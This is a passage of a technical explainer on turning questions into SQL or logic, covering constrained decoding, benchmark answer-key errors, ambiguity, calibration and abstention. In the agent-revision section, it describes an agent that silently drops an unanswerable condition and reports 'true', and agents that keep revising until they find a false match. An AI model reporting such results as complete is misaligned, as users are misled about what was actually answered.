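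PICARD cut the share of unusable queries from 12% to 2%, and the average time per query rose only from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds. But the share of questions with the right result rose by about 5 percentage points, half the fall in unusable queries, so roughly half of the queries that PICARD made valid still seem to have been wrong. Dave and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a benchmark that combines eighteen datasets, where constrained decoding gave consistent but partial gains.

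A constraint can also lower accuracy if its grammar omits parts of the query language. PICARD's checker covers only part of SQL. *Domain Adaptation of a State of the Art Text-to-SQL Model* (2023) tested PICARD on queries that used text functions, and accuracy on one database fell from 62.8% without PICARD to 17.9% with it. For queries with SQL's WITH clause, which names an intermediate result, accuracy on the same database fell from 50% to zero.

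A model that knows which columns exist must still choose the right one. Matching the words of a question to tables, columns and values is called schema linking, and the lexicon used to do it. Current systems give the model much more than a list of names. *ReToolSQL* (2026) adds the meaning of each column, the number of distinct values, their range and some typical examples. Suppose the hospital had a column called `sev`, with values from 1 to 5, and another called `outcome`, with values such as "recovered" and "died". It would be hard to tell from the names alone which one the officer needs, but the values suggest that `outcome` is closer to what she means by "serious".

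### Drafting, running and revising

A parser can also check a query by running it. In *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding*, Wang, Tatwawadi and colleagues ran partly written queries and discarded the faulty ones. An agent, a language model that can use tools and act on the results, can go further and revise its draft.

For the officer's question, an agent might first write a condition on `Took.date`. The database returns an error because there is no such column, so the agent removes the condition. Its second draft looks for "Seizure" with a capital S and finds nothing, so the agent looks up the stored values and corrects the spelling. The third draft returns "true", and the agent stops. This query runs without errors, but it no longer checks the timing of the reaction, and the agent should tell the officer that the database could not answer that part of her question.

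An empty result can also mean either that the query is wrong or that nothing matches. An agent that keeps revising its query until it finds something will sometimes return a false match when the correct answer is that there is none. In the case of the job advertisements, nearly half of the correct queries found nothing.

*SIRIUS-SQL* (2026), a strong recent system, gives its models an enriched description of the schema and collects up to 32 candidate queries per question from several language models. One is trained specifically for SQL, and the others are general models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system runs the candidates, tries to repair those that fail and then chooses one, taking its confidence into account. Like the older design, it generates candidates and chooses between them, but language models replace the lexicon and the grammar. Google Cloud has instead focused on training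 a single model to write good SQL, on the grounds that a better core model also improves any larger system built around it.

### What a rule can enforce

ServiceNow, the company behind PICARD, distinguishes two requirements for a query. It must be valid, so that it runs without an error, and it must correctly reflect the meaning of the question. A program can enforce most of the first requirement because it has access to the rules of SQL and the schema, but it has no such access to what the officer meant.

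The officer's query is valid with or without the join between Took and Had, and both versions return "true" on the hospital's records. If the records did not include Ben's seizure, only the version without the join would still return "true", because of Dev. PICARD would accept both versions, and an agent would get no error message from either.

One possible counterexample is Precise, a 2003 system that Liang and colleagues describe as having 100% precision on the geography questions. It matched words to the database by fixed heuristics and refused any question it classed as intractable, so it correctly answered 77.5% of the questions. That precision is impressive, but it depends on the matches being right. If the only column in a hospital's database that matched "serious" recorded intensity, a system like this could accept a question that used "serious" in another sense and answer it as if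 it were about intensity.

Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, divides the work between a language model and a grammar. The model resolves ambiguities, such as which word a phrase like "with a telescope" belongs to, and the grammar then uses fixed rules to turn the result into a logical form. The grammar got all 33 sentences right, but only after their ambiguities had been resolved. A language model producing exact parses by itself linked only 12.4% of words correctly, and Coppola concludes that the grammar is necessary. That conclusion seems too strong, given how well language models now write SQL. The fixed rules also keep whatever reading the model chose, so they can't correct a wrong one.

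A stricter constraint may help with questions that people ask repeatedly. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026) uses templates to constrain what the model can write. If the officer asks about a different drug every month, a colleague could check a template's joins once and leave the model to fill in the drug's name. The model could still pick this template for a question that only sounds similar, such as whether any patient had a serious reaction after stopping the drug.

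## How often the translation is wrong

As of August 2026, the best text-to-SQL systems got about 18% of the questions wrong on BIRD, one of the most widely used tests, compared with about 7% for people. Both figures are less reliable than they look because the test's answer key contains many errors.

### Three benchmarks

A text-to-SQL benchmark is a set of questions about databases, each with a reference query that a person wrote. Spider, from 2018, has 10,181 questions on 200 databases, according to LLM Stats' *Spider*, and eleven college students wrote the queries. It has become fairly easy for language models; GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 86.6%.

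BIRD is harder because its data is closer to what organisations store. The BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, describes 12,751 questions on 95 databases, which cover fields from hockey to healthcare and contain many untidy values. The benchmark also supplies "external knowledge", such as a note that only accounts of type "OWNER" qualify for a loan. In March 2023, these notes raised ChatGPT's score from 26.8% to 39.3%, but a real user may not think to write one.

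The third benchmark, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, takes its 632 problems from company databases, which often have more than 1,000 columns. A solution can exceed 100 lines of SQL. OpenAI's o1-preview, an advanced model when the benchmark came out, solved 17.1% of the problems. Most developers who want a plain text-to-SQL test use Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions.

The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the parser's query and the reference query return matching results on the same database. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that scoring programs differ in how they treat extra columns, row order and empty results. A request for a list of customers could correctly return names, ID numbers or both, but most programs accept only one.

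In June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 took first place on BIRD with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. By late August the top score was 82%, according to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*. That paper also presents a model, ReViSQL-K2.6, that did much better on a corrected set of BIRD questions.

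| Test | Best score | People |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD leaderboard | 82% | 92.96% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev, with corrected reference queries | 92.97% | – |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 90.31% | – |

On BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of about 500 questions, ReViSQL-K2.6 scored 92.97% by writing 16 queries per question and choosing one that returned the most common result. With a single query per question, it scored 91.37%. Thinking Machines describes this as matching people, but the human score comes from data engineers and database students who answered different questions, and BIRD marked their answers against its own uncorrected ones, so the two scores are not really comparable.

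The 90% score on Spider 2.0-Snow also needs some caution. XLANG Lab published the answers to all the questions in December 2024 so that developers could score their own systems, but a developer can keep adjusting a system until it reproduces the answers.

### Same result, different meaning

Suppose the officer asks how many patients had a reaction. One parser counts the rows of the Had table, and another counts the different patients in it:

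| Query | Result on the hospital's records | Result if Ben also had a rash |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Had` | 3 | 4 |
| `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT patient) FROM Had` | 3 | 3 |

The first query counts reactions, which is not what she asked for. Each patient in the current records has only one reaction, so both queries score as correct on execution accuracy.

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, define a correct query q as one that has the same denotation as the reference query g on every possible database w:

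⟦q⟧w = ⟦g⟧w, for all w

No program can decide this for every pair of SQL queries. Zhong and colleagues therefore approximate it with a small set of databases, chosen so that a wrong query will probably give a different result on at least one of them. They build the set in three steps:

1. A program makes "neighbours" of the reference query by changing one thing at a time. It might turn "age ≥ 34" into "age > 34", swap one column for another or drop a condition. There are 94 neighbours per query on average.
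2. It fills 1,000 databases with random values, plus some values from the query and others close to them. For a condition on age 34, it would include people aged 33, 34 and 35.
3. It goes through the databases and keeps one only if the reference query and some neighbour give different results on it, and no database kept so far separates those two.

For the officer's question, one neighbour would lack the word DISTINCT, and the program would keep the first database in which a patient had two reactions.

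On Spider, 5% of the neighbours went undetected with a single database, and less than 1% went undetected with all 1,000 random databases. Some of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the reference query. One went undetected because the reference query was wrong. It searched for cities with a population between 160,000 and 90,000, which no city can have, so changing one of the numbers made no difference.

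Zhong and colleagues then re-scored 21 systems from the Spider leaderboard with their own method. Spider's official method compared the clauses of each system's query with those of the reference query, not the results, so it rejected some correct queries that were worded differently. Its false negative rate was 2.5% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. A bug also made it ignore join conditions. Zhong and colleagues read 100 queries on which the two methods disagreed, and their own method was right about all of them.

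Passing such a test suite does not prove that two queries are equivalent. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) warn in *ParSEval* that random data often lacks the combination of values that would separate them. Their tool generates test databases automatically and shows the user one on which the two queries return different results, if it finds one.

Lucky matches seem to be common. During a trial training run, Thinking Machines took the queries that had earned a reward for returning the right result and used a solver to test whether each was equivalent to the reference query on databases up to a certain size. Thinking Machines found that 32.8% were not. Some of these may differ from the reference only on databases that would never exist in practice, and a half-trained model probably makes more lucky guesses than a finished one. Even so, the share is far higher than the 5% of neighbours would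 suggest.

### Errors in the answer key

A test suite cannot help when the reference query is wrong, because it only checks more strictly for agreement with that wrong query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev and in the 121 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries were public.

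The four researchers first gave each example to an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model, which could run up to 30 steps of checks on the database before it wrote a report. Two of them then independently reviewed every example the agent flagged, and all four discussed the cases where those two disagreed. On BIRD Mini-Dev, they confirmed 228 of the agent's 274 reports. Finally, they searched for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases, and added errors that the company Arcwise had found earlier.

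They ended up with errors in 52.8% of the BIRD Mini-Dev examples and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples. Some examples had errors of more than one type:

| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not follow the logic of the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query does not fit the data or the schema | 152 | 44 |
| The query or the supplied note gets a fact about the field wrong | 28 | 9 |
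| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one error | 263 of 498 | 76 of 121 |

The 52.8% figure includes many errors in the questions or the external knowledge, as well as errors in the reference queries. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* reports that the full clean-up of BIRD Mini-Dev changed 26.5% of the queries. Some of the errors are small, such as calculating a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year.

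On the other hand, Jin and colleagues probably missed some errors, because people did not review every example that the agent had passed. In a later check of BIRD's training questions, o3 caught only 24.5% of the errors that human experts found. But the agent in the audit found 138 of the 161 errors that Arcwise had already reported, so the number it missed is hard to estimate. The Spider 2.0-Snow figure may also be out of date, since the benchmark's developers revised their reference queries in October 2025, after the audit.

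### What correction did to the scores

Jin and colleagues also took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had errors. In six cases they added records to the database so that a wrong query could no longer return the right result. They then ran both the original and the corrected questions through all 16 open-source agents on the BIRD leaderboard that they could reproduce.

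Twelve agents scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower, with relative changes from -7% to +31%. Agents moved five places in the ranking on average. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and rose from 7th place to a tie for 1st, while MAC-SQL rose from 14th to 5th. OpenSearch-SQL fell from 2nd to 11th, and the previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to 7th.

With 100 questions, each is worth one percentage point, so one or two corrections can change the order of agents with similar scores. That might explain some of the reshuffling, but not CHESS's 19-point change. The agents ranked in a similar order on the 100 original questions and the full development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation between their rankings on the original and corrected questions was only 0.32.

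CHESS's score rose partly because some of its answers had been right all along. Of the 26 answers that went from wrong to right, 12 did so when only the reference query changed, and 11 of those matched the new reference query. In five of the 12, the original annotator had omitted DISTINCT when counting. Other agents had omitted it too, and lost points once the reference queries were corrected. For CHESS's other 14 answers, Jin and colleagues had also revised the question or the external knowledge, so clearer instructions may have helped. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of an agent's answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong.

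So a published score can be much too low or much too high. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) audited Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, and traced more than two-thirds of the apparent failures to flawed labels. At that rate, a system that scored 80% would have about 13 successes among its 20 apparent failures per 100 questions, and its true accuracy would be about 93%. But if 32.8% of its matches were lucky, as in the training run at Thinking Machines, only about 54 of its 80 apparent successes would be real. Neither proportion comes from a system with that score, and both corrections could apply at once.

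The human score is puzzling for the same reason. If the answer key is this bad, people who answered correctly should have lost a lot of points. Perhaps BIRD's hidden test set is cleaner than the parts researchers have audited, or the people made the same mistakes as the annotators.

The scores on corrected questions, the best evidence available, suggest that a strong parser can now get about nine in ten BIRD questions right when it has been trained on other BIRD questions and is given the external knowledge. GlaxoSmithKline's experience with GPT-4 suggests that accuracy would be lower at a company with hundreds of undocumented tables.

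### Five kinds of mistake

The people who wrote the reference queries were translating English into SQL too, and they made much the same mistakes as the machines. Four of these five examples are theirs:

- Wrong column. A question asks which special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The query uses a column of "K-12" enrolment, which includes kindergarten.
- Wrong join. To count how many later patents cite a given patent, a query has to look for it among the cited patents. Two reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow matched it to the citing patents instead.
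- Wrong aggregation. A question asks how much a customer spends on an average book order. A model averaged the prices of the individual books instead of the order totals, and got the right number because each of his orders contained one book.
- Missing filter. Several queries about Californian schools also include school districts, because they lack a condition on the column that tells the two apart. The annotators had marked that column as "unuseful".
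- Misread value. A query looks for the slowest lap in a motor race, but the database stores lap times as text. In alphabetical order, an 11-minute lap comes before a 2-minute one, because 1 comes before 2. Jin and colleagues had to add an 11-minute lap to the database to expose the error.

All five queries run without an error message. The schools and lap times queries show the most common type of error in the audit, a poor understanding of the data, which affected about 58% of the faulty examples in both benchmarks. To avoid it, the annotators needed to look at what the columns contained, and knowing more SQL would not have helped much.

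Models sometimes fail even when given the knowledge they need. One question about recipes came with a definition of "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but a model accepted any value below 5. Thinking Machines attributed 24.2% of the failures in one validation set to models ignoring information they were given.

### Translation into logic

There are fewer measurements of translation into logic, and they vary more. Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser was rarely wrong when it returned a logical form for a geography question, but the questions were narrow and the predicates were fixed in advance. Results are much worse for AI agents that turn instructions into formal plans or safety rules. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 related studies and concluded that language models usually produce well-formed expressions, but that these often differ in meaning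 from the original sentence.

On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL is a language for describing a starting situation, the available actions and a goal, so that a planning program can work out the steps. Translating into it may be hard partly because the model has to describe a small world as well as a question about it, and one forgotten condition on an action can make the whole description wrong.

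This evidence is thin. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, each of which rests on one or two studies in a narrow field. Their main search also ended in May 2026, so we can't safely conclude that current models still get two out of three translations wrong.

The gap between a well-formed expression and a correct one is easy to see in temporal logic, which adds signs for time to ordinary logic and is the most common formal language in the studies they reviewed. Suppose the hospital wants an AI agent to log in before it opens any patient's record. Here are two possible translations:

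- ¬open U login
- F login

The first formula uses U for "until" and means that the agent logs in and opens no record before then. The second uses F for "at some point in the future" and means only that the agent eventually logs in. An agent that opened every record and then logged in would break the hospital's rule, but a verifier could prove that it satisfied the second formula.

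## Handling several candidate translations

When a parser ranks the wrong query first, the right one may still be among its other candidates, but a system that runs only the top candidate discards them. The system could instead average the answers from several candidates, show them separately, ask the user what she meant, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on whether there is a user to ask and on the reliability of the parser's confidence, which is often poor.

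### Averaging the answers

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's system, "Will drug A seriously harm Carla?" The system refuses to approve a prescription if the probability of harm is above 0.1. The parser finds three candidate parses, which differ in what they count as serious:

| Reading of "seriously harm" | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cause a life-threatening reaction | 0.6 | 0.02 |
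| Put her in hospital overnight | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Cause a reaction she would call intense | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The weight of a candidate z is p(z | question), the parser's probability that z is what the doctor meant. The last column is P(answer | z), the probability of "yes" that the world model returns for that query. The average uses both:

P(answer | question) = Σ p(z | question) × P(answer | z), summed over all candidates z

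For Carla, this gives (0.6 × 0.02) + (0.3 × 0.30) + (0.1 × 0.90) = 0.192. Whether she gets the drug depends on the method:

| Method | Probability of harm | Decision at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Top parse only | 0.02 | Approve |
| Average | 0.192 | Refuse |
| Worst case | 0.90 | Refuse |

Using only the top parse is reckless here because there is a 40% chance that the doctor meant something else, and harm is far more likely under both of the other readings, which contribute 0.18 of the 0.192 weighted average. Using the worst case is too cautious because it ignores the weights. It would still be 0.90 if the "intense" reading had a weight of 0.001, and a parser that lists enough candidates will nearly always include an alarming one.

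The formula assumes that the intended reading is on the list and that the doctor's question carries no information about Carla beyond its meaning. The second assumption can also fail. A doctor who asks about seizures may have just seen Carla twitch, and then the true probability is higher than the world model's.

### When to ask instead

Averaging is right when the doctor had one meaning in mind, the system can't find out which, and it has to act on a single number. In that case, 0.192 is the probability that Carla suffers what the doctor calls serious harm. An automatic guardrail that checks thousands of actions is often in this position, although the 2025 Scientist AI design is more cautious and treats an action as a violation if it is one under any plausible interpretation.

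If the doctor is at the keyboard, it is usually better to ask her. Suppose that refusing the drug has a cost of 1 and that harm has a cost of 10, which is what makes 0.1 the right threshold. The expected costs are:

- Approve: 10 × 0.192 = 1.92.
- Refuse: 1.
- Ask, then decide: 0.6 × (10 × 0.02) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52. The system approves if the doctor meant a life-threatening reaction and refuses otherwise.

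So asking reduces the harm by 0.48, which makes it worthwhile unless the interruption is at least about half as bad as going without the drug. This calculation treats all harm as equally bad. If a life-threatening reaction is much worse than an intense one, each reading needs its own harm value and threshold.

An average can also be uninformative. None of the three readings gives the answer 0.192, and the doctor might take it for a 19% risk to Carla's life. Averages of counts are worse. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) discusses a BIRD question about how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts rows and returns 2,260, but there are only 55 different accounts. If both readings were equally likely, the average would be 1,157.5, which is wrong under both readings.

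A system can avoid this by answering each reading separately. The doctor would see 0.02 for a life-threatening reaction, 0.30 for a night in hospital and 0.90 for an intense reaction, and she might well find all three useful. In a simulated conversation, answering each reading took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question, presumably because a user who sees her answer doesn't need to reply. Real users may be less happy to read several answers, especially as many as ten.

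By default, most commercial assistants neither ask users to clarify an ambiguous question nor return several readings of it. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions that it classifies as ambiguous, and Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question only where its authors have instructed it to. When these products answer, they return one reading and state which one they used.

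### Whether parsers find both readings

All of these methods fail if the parser never considers the reading the user intended. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, tested for this failure with questions that have two or three valid readings. One question asks for screenwriters and editors on work-for-hire contracts, where the contract condition may apply to both groups or only to the editors.

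The models were told that a question might be ambiguous and asked to write a query for every reading. The best model, Llama 3 70B, found 31% of the readings of ambiguous questions, compared with about 65% for clear ones. It found every reading for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. It also strongly favored one kind of reading. When it found a correct reading of a question like the one about screenwriters, that reading applied the condition to both groups 98% of the time.

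Training models to give several readings helps a lot. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a model trained this way with reinforcement learning found all the readings for 74.1% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions. But general-purpose models still tend to settle on one reading, as the experiment by Xu and colleagues shows. They wrote 204 sets of three requests that differed in a single choice. One request in each set left the choice open, and the other two each specified one reading. For example, "average rental price per day" can mean the average of the daily prices or the average price divided by the average duration. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the first reading gives $2.00 and the second gives $1.50.

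The prompt asked for SQL for any other reading the request supported. Xu and colleagues looked only at sets where a model had answered both specific requests correctly, which showed it could write both queries. For the open request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both queries in 58% of these sets, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. The models did especially poorly when several rows tied for the top value. None gave both the single-row answer and the full list in more than one set.

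Averaging over candidate queries has a serious problem when the parser's samples miss a valid reading. A common way to estimate p(z | question) is to run the parser several times and count how often each query appears. Xu and colleagues drew five samples per request on 55 of the sets, and no model's samples contained both readings in more than 14 of them. All five samples for an ambiguous request can therefore share one reading, in which case the other gets an estimated weight of zero and averaging is no better than using the top parse.

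One remedy is to have the model first decide whether a request is ambiguous, then answer each reading in a separate call. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of ambiguous requests for which the model covered every reading by 29 to 63 percentage points, without lowering precision on clear requests. The method lists the readings but doesn't weight them, so it is more useful for showing users their options than for averaging over the readings.

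### Ambiguous questions and unstable parsers

Samples can also differ when the question is clear, because the parser is unreliable. Asking the user doesn't help in that case, since she has already said what she meant. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, separate ambiguous questions from unreliable parsing for questions about medical records at the drug company Bayer. One of their examples is "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", where "over 18" could refer to a patient's age now or at diagnosis.

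Their system first writes several interpretations of the question in plain English and then several SQL queries for each. If the interpretations differ in meaning, the question is probably ambiguous, and the system should ask the user. If queries for the same interpretation give different answers, the parser is unstable, and an expert should review the query. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi tried this on 2,180 answers from five models and split each measure at its median:

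| Ambiguity | Instability | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.5% |
| High | Low | 3.3% |
| Low | High | 3.8% |
| High | High | 8.9% |

The last group contained a quarter of the answers and 48 of the 95 errors. A hospital with one expert could therefore catch about half of the errors by having her check a quarter of the queries, twice as many as she would catch by checking the same number at random. A simpler measure, the overall spread of the answers, predicted errors about as well in this test, but the split also indicates whether to ask the user or the expert.

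### Calibration

Averaging also needs accurate weights. Suppose the weights in Carla's case should be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but an overconfident parser reports 0.9, 0.075 and 0.025. The average falls from 0.192 to 0.063, so the system approves the drug.

A parser is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of its queries that are correct, so that about 60% of the queries with a confidence of 0.6 are right. To measure this, researchers usually sort the queries into bins by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

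ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over all bins b

Here n_b is the number of queries in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a parser writes 60 queries with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right (80%), and writes 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 20 right (50%). Its error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

*Calibrated Interpretation* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) is an early study of calibration in semantic parsers, covering models such as T5 and BART. Most of the parsers trained for the study were fairly well calibrated on instructions to a digital assistant, but the same models were overconfident on SQL. The smallest T5 had a token-level calibration error of 1.27 points on one set of assistant instructions and 7.64 on Spider, a text-to-SQL dataset. Dataset size explains little of this difference. The assistant datasets were much larger,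 but training the model on only as many assistant examples as Spider has raised the error to just 2.40.

Some of the overconfidence on SQL came from strict marking, which counted a query as wrong if it used single quotation marks where the reference had double ones. When queries were judged by their results on a test suite instead, a mid-sized T5 was still overconfident, but much less so. The study also found that the probability of a query's least certain token is a good measure of confidence in the whole query. Averaging over all tokens instead raised BART's calibration error on assistant instructions from about 6 to 17 points, because the many easy tokens hid the doubtful one.

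These models are old now, but today's models can be overconfident too. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to review its own queries, revise them if necessary and state its confidence. It gave 99% of them a confidence of at least 0.9, but fewer than half were correct.

### Agreement or a second opinion

To decide which questions to answer, a system needs confidence scores that rank correct queries above wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. The parser with 68 correct queries out of 100 could report a confidence of 0.68 for every query and have zero calibration error, but users couldn't tell which 68 were right. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random correct query has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better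 than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Richardson compared several confidence scores on 800 BIRD questions about eight databases. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and the most frequent one counted as its answer. These answers had an execution accuracy of 45.1%. Some of the scores measure how far the eight queries agree. Others come from a language model judge that reads the question, the schema and the query and estimates the probability that the query is correct.

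| Source of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Agreement among the results | 0.613 |
| Agreement among the query structures | 0.619 |
| The model's own probability for the query | 0.669 |
| Agreement among the exact queries | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| Both judges combined | 0.822 |

Agreement among samples is a weak signal of correctness because the model often makes the same mistake in all eight. Surprisingly, this was worst on the simpler queries, where the samples were often unanimous and wrong. A judge can detect that a query averages the wrong thing even when every sample repeats the error. Combining the two judges, which come from different companies, helped because they made different errors (their scores had a correlation of only 0.43). After Richardson fitted the combination on separate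 data, its calibration error was about 3 points.

GPT-4o-mini is a weak parser by current standards, and the advantage of judging may be smaller for a strong one. When Richardson used the somewhat better GPT-4.1-mini to write the queries and GPT-4o-mini to judge them, the judge scored 0.677 and agreement 0.641. A judge probably needs to be at least as capable as the parser. BIRD's answer key has many errors, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be correct verdicts.

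Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, found the opposite ranking on a related task, in which models answer questions directly from a table without writing SQL. On the harder of two benchmarks, agreement scored 0.78 to 0.86, while models' assessments of their own answers scored 0.42 to 0.76. The models also overstated their confidence, which averaged 89% to 99% on the easier benchmark, where only 66% to 76% of their answers were correct.

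Richardson's judges had a query whose logic they could check, whereas Voss's models had only an answer to judge. If that explains the studies' different results, it favours formal queries, because a second model can check a query's logic but can't check a bare number in the same way. But the models and questions also differed, so this is only a guess.

### Declining to answer

A system with a useful confidence score can decline the questions on which it scores low, which researchers call abstention. The error rate among the questions it does answer is its selective risk. Richardson chose thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half:

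| Target for selective risk | Share of questions answered | Selective risk in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% |

These figures are for a score that combines all the signals. With agreement alone, no threshold met any of the targets. Even the combined score falls far short of what a hospital would want, since the system declines 73% of questions and gets a quarter of the rest wrong. This is mostly because the underlying parser was wrong more often than right.

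A threshold that worked on past questions may fail on new ones by bad luck. Conformal abstention is a way to choose the threshold that comes with a guarantee:

1. Collect n calibration questions and mark the parser's answer to each as right or wrong.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the system would have given. Call this number k. Questions that it declines do not count as errors.
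3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α, the risk the user will accept. If there is none, decline everything.

With 199 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the system can lower its threshold as long as it answers no more than 19 of them wrongly, because (19 + 1) / 200 = 0.10. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets the next question wrong. If new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, the probability that the system answers the next one wrongly is at most 10%. This holds even if the confidence score is bad, but the system then has to decline more questions.

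The guarantee limits wrong answers to 10% of all questions, including those the system declines, so if the system answers only half of them, up to 20% of its answers may be wrong. The guarantee also no longer holds when the questions differ from those used to set the threshold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied a related method that directly limits selective risk (the error rate among the answers given) on tasks such as answering trivia questions and finding names in text. When Kotte applied a threshold set on one dataset to another, the risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

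### Who decides what counts as an error

The guarantee also depends on the marks in step 1, which for text-to-SQL usually come from the same single-database check as execution accuracy. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a nominal 10% guarantee, using 508 reworded Spider questions. Each parser wrote 50 queries per question. The system answered with the most common result, and its confidence was the share of queries that gave that result. For two of the parsers, two SQL experts then judged all 1,028 distinct answers without seeing the reference queries, and they agreed on whether an answer was right or wrong 97.9% of the time.

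| Standard for a correct answer | Risk with XiYanSQL | Risk with Kwai-AutoSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Same result as the reference on one database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Same result on a whole test suite | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| The experts' judgement | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The system's error rate almost exactly matched the promised rate when measured by its own scoring, but experts judged that it gave wrong answers to 17% to 20% of all questions, nearly twice the promised rate. Because the system declined some questions, the error rate among the answers it gave was even higher.

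Stricter marking with a test suite would not have solved the problem, because it underestimated the risk for one parser and overestimated it for the other. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that passed the test suite, and only about 37% of those that failed it. Faulty reference queries are one reason. To find the phone number of a student called Timmothy Ward, one reference query searches for the name in lower case, but the database stores it with capitals, so the search finds nothing. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a defective reference query.

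The expert figures come from one run of two parsers, and the experts left some questions undecided because the wording was too vague. For these, Liu and colleagues used the test suite's result. They also tried other ways of scoring the undecided questions, and the risk based on the experts' judgement was always at least 6 points higher than the risk the system reported. A hospital that wants a real 10% guarantee should therefore have its own experts mark the calibration questions. About two hundred questions would be enough for the calculation above.

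### How much a system must decline

There is a limit to what any confidence score can achieve. Let μ be the parser's error rate when it answers everything, α the target for selective risk, and c the share of questions it answers. At most a share α of its answers may be wrong, so they account for errors on at most αc of all questions. All the other errors have to be among the declined questions, of which there are 1 − c. Therefore

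μ ≤ αc + (1 − c)

and solving for the share that the system declines gives

1 − c ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte proves a slightly more general version and shows that a system can reach this minimum only if its score ranks the errors perfectly, so that it never declines a correct answer while still giving wrong ones. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate among the answers stays at μ however many questions the system declines, so the system has to decline everything when μ is above the target.

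Richardson's parser had an error rate μ of 0.549. To reach a selective risk of 24%, it would have had to decline at least (0.549 − 0.24) / 0.76, or about 41%, of the questions, even with a perfect confidence score. It actually declined 73%, so a better score could have let it answer at most another 32% of the questions at the same risk. A parser that is wrong on 18% of questions, like the best ones on BIRD, would have to decline at least about 14% to reach a selective risk of 5%.

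Asking the user a clarifying question can lower μ, which is the only way to get below the minimum. Xu and colleagues looked at 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings. Four models matched BIRD's reading 25% of the time and either reading 57% of the time, so many of the answers counted as errors were correct under the other reading. If clarifying questions removed a third of the errors of a parser with a μ of 0.18, μ would fall to 0.12, and the share of questions it had to decline to keep selective risk at 5% would fall from 14% to about 7%.

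## What ordinary language can say that query languages cannot

A clarifying question helps only if the parser can turn the user's answer into a query. Three different problems can get in the way:

- The query language cannot express the meaning. No formula of first-order logic says that most patients recovered, so the system needs a stronger language.
- The language could express the meaning, but the schema lacks the words. The hospital's tables have no place for what an agency thinks about a drug, so someone has to add one.
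- The language can express several meanings, and the sentence does not choose between them. "Every reviewer read a report" may be about one report or many, so someone has to ask.

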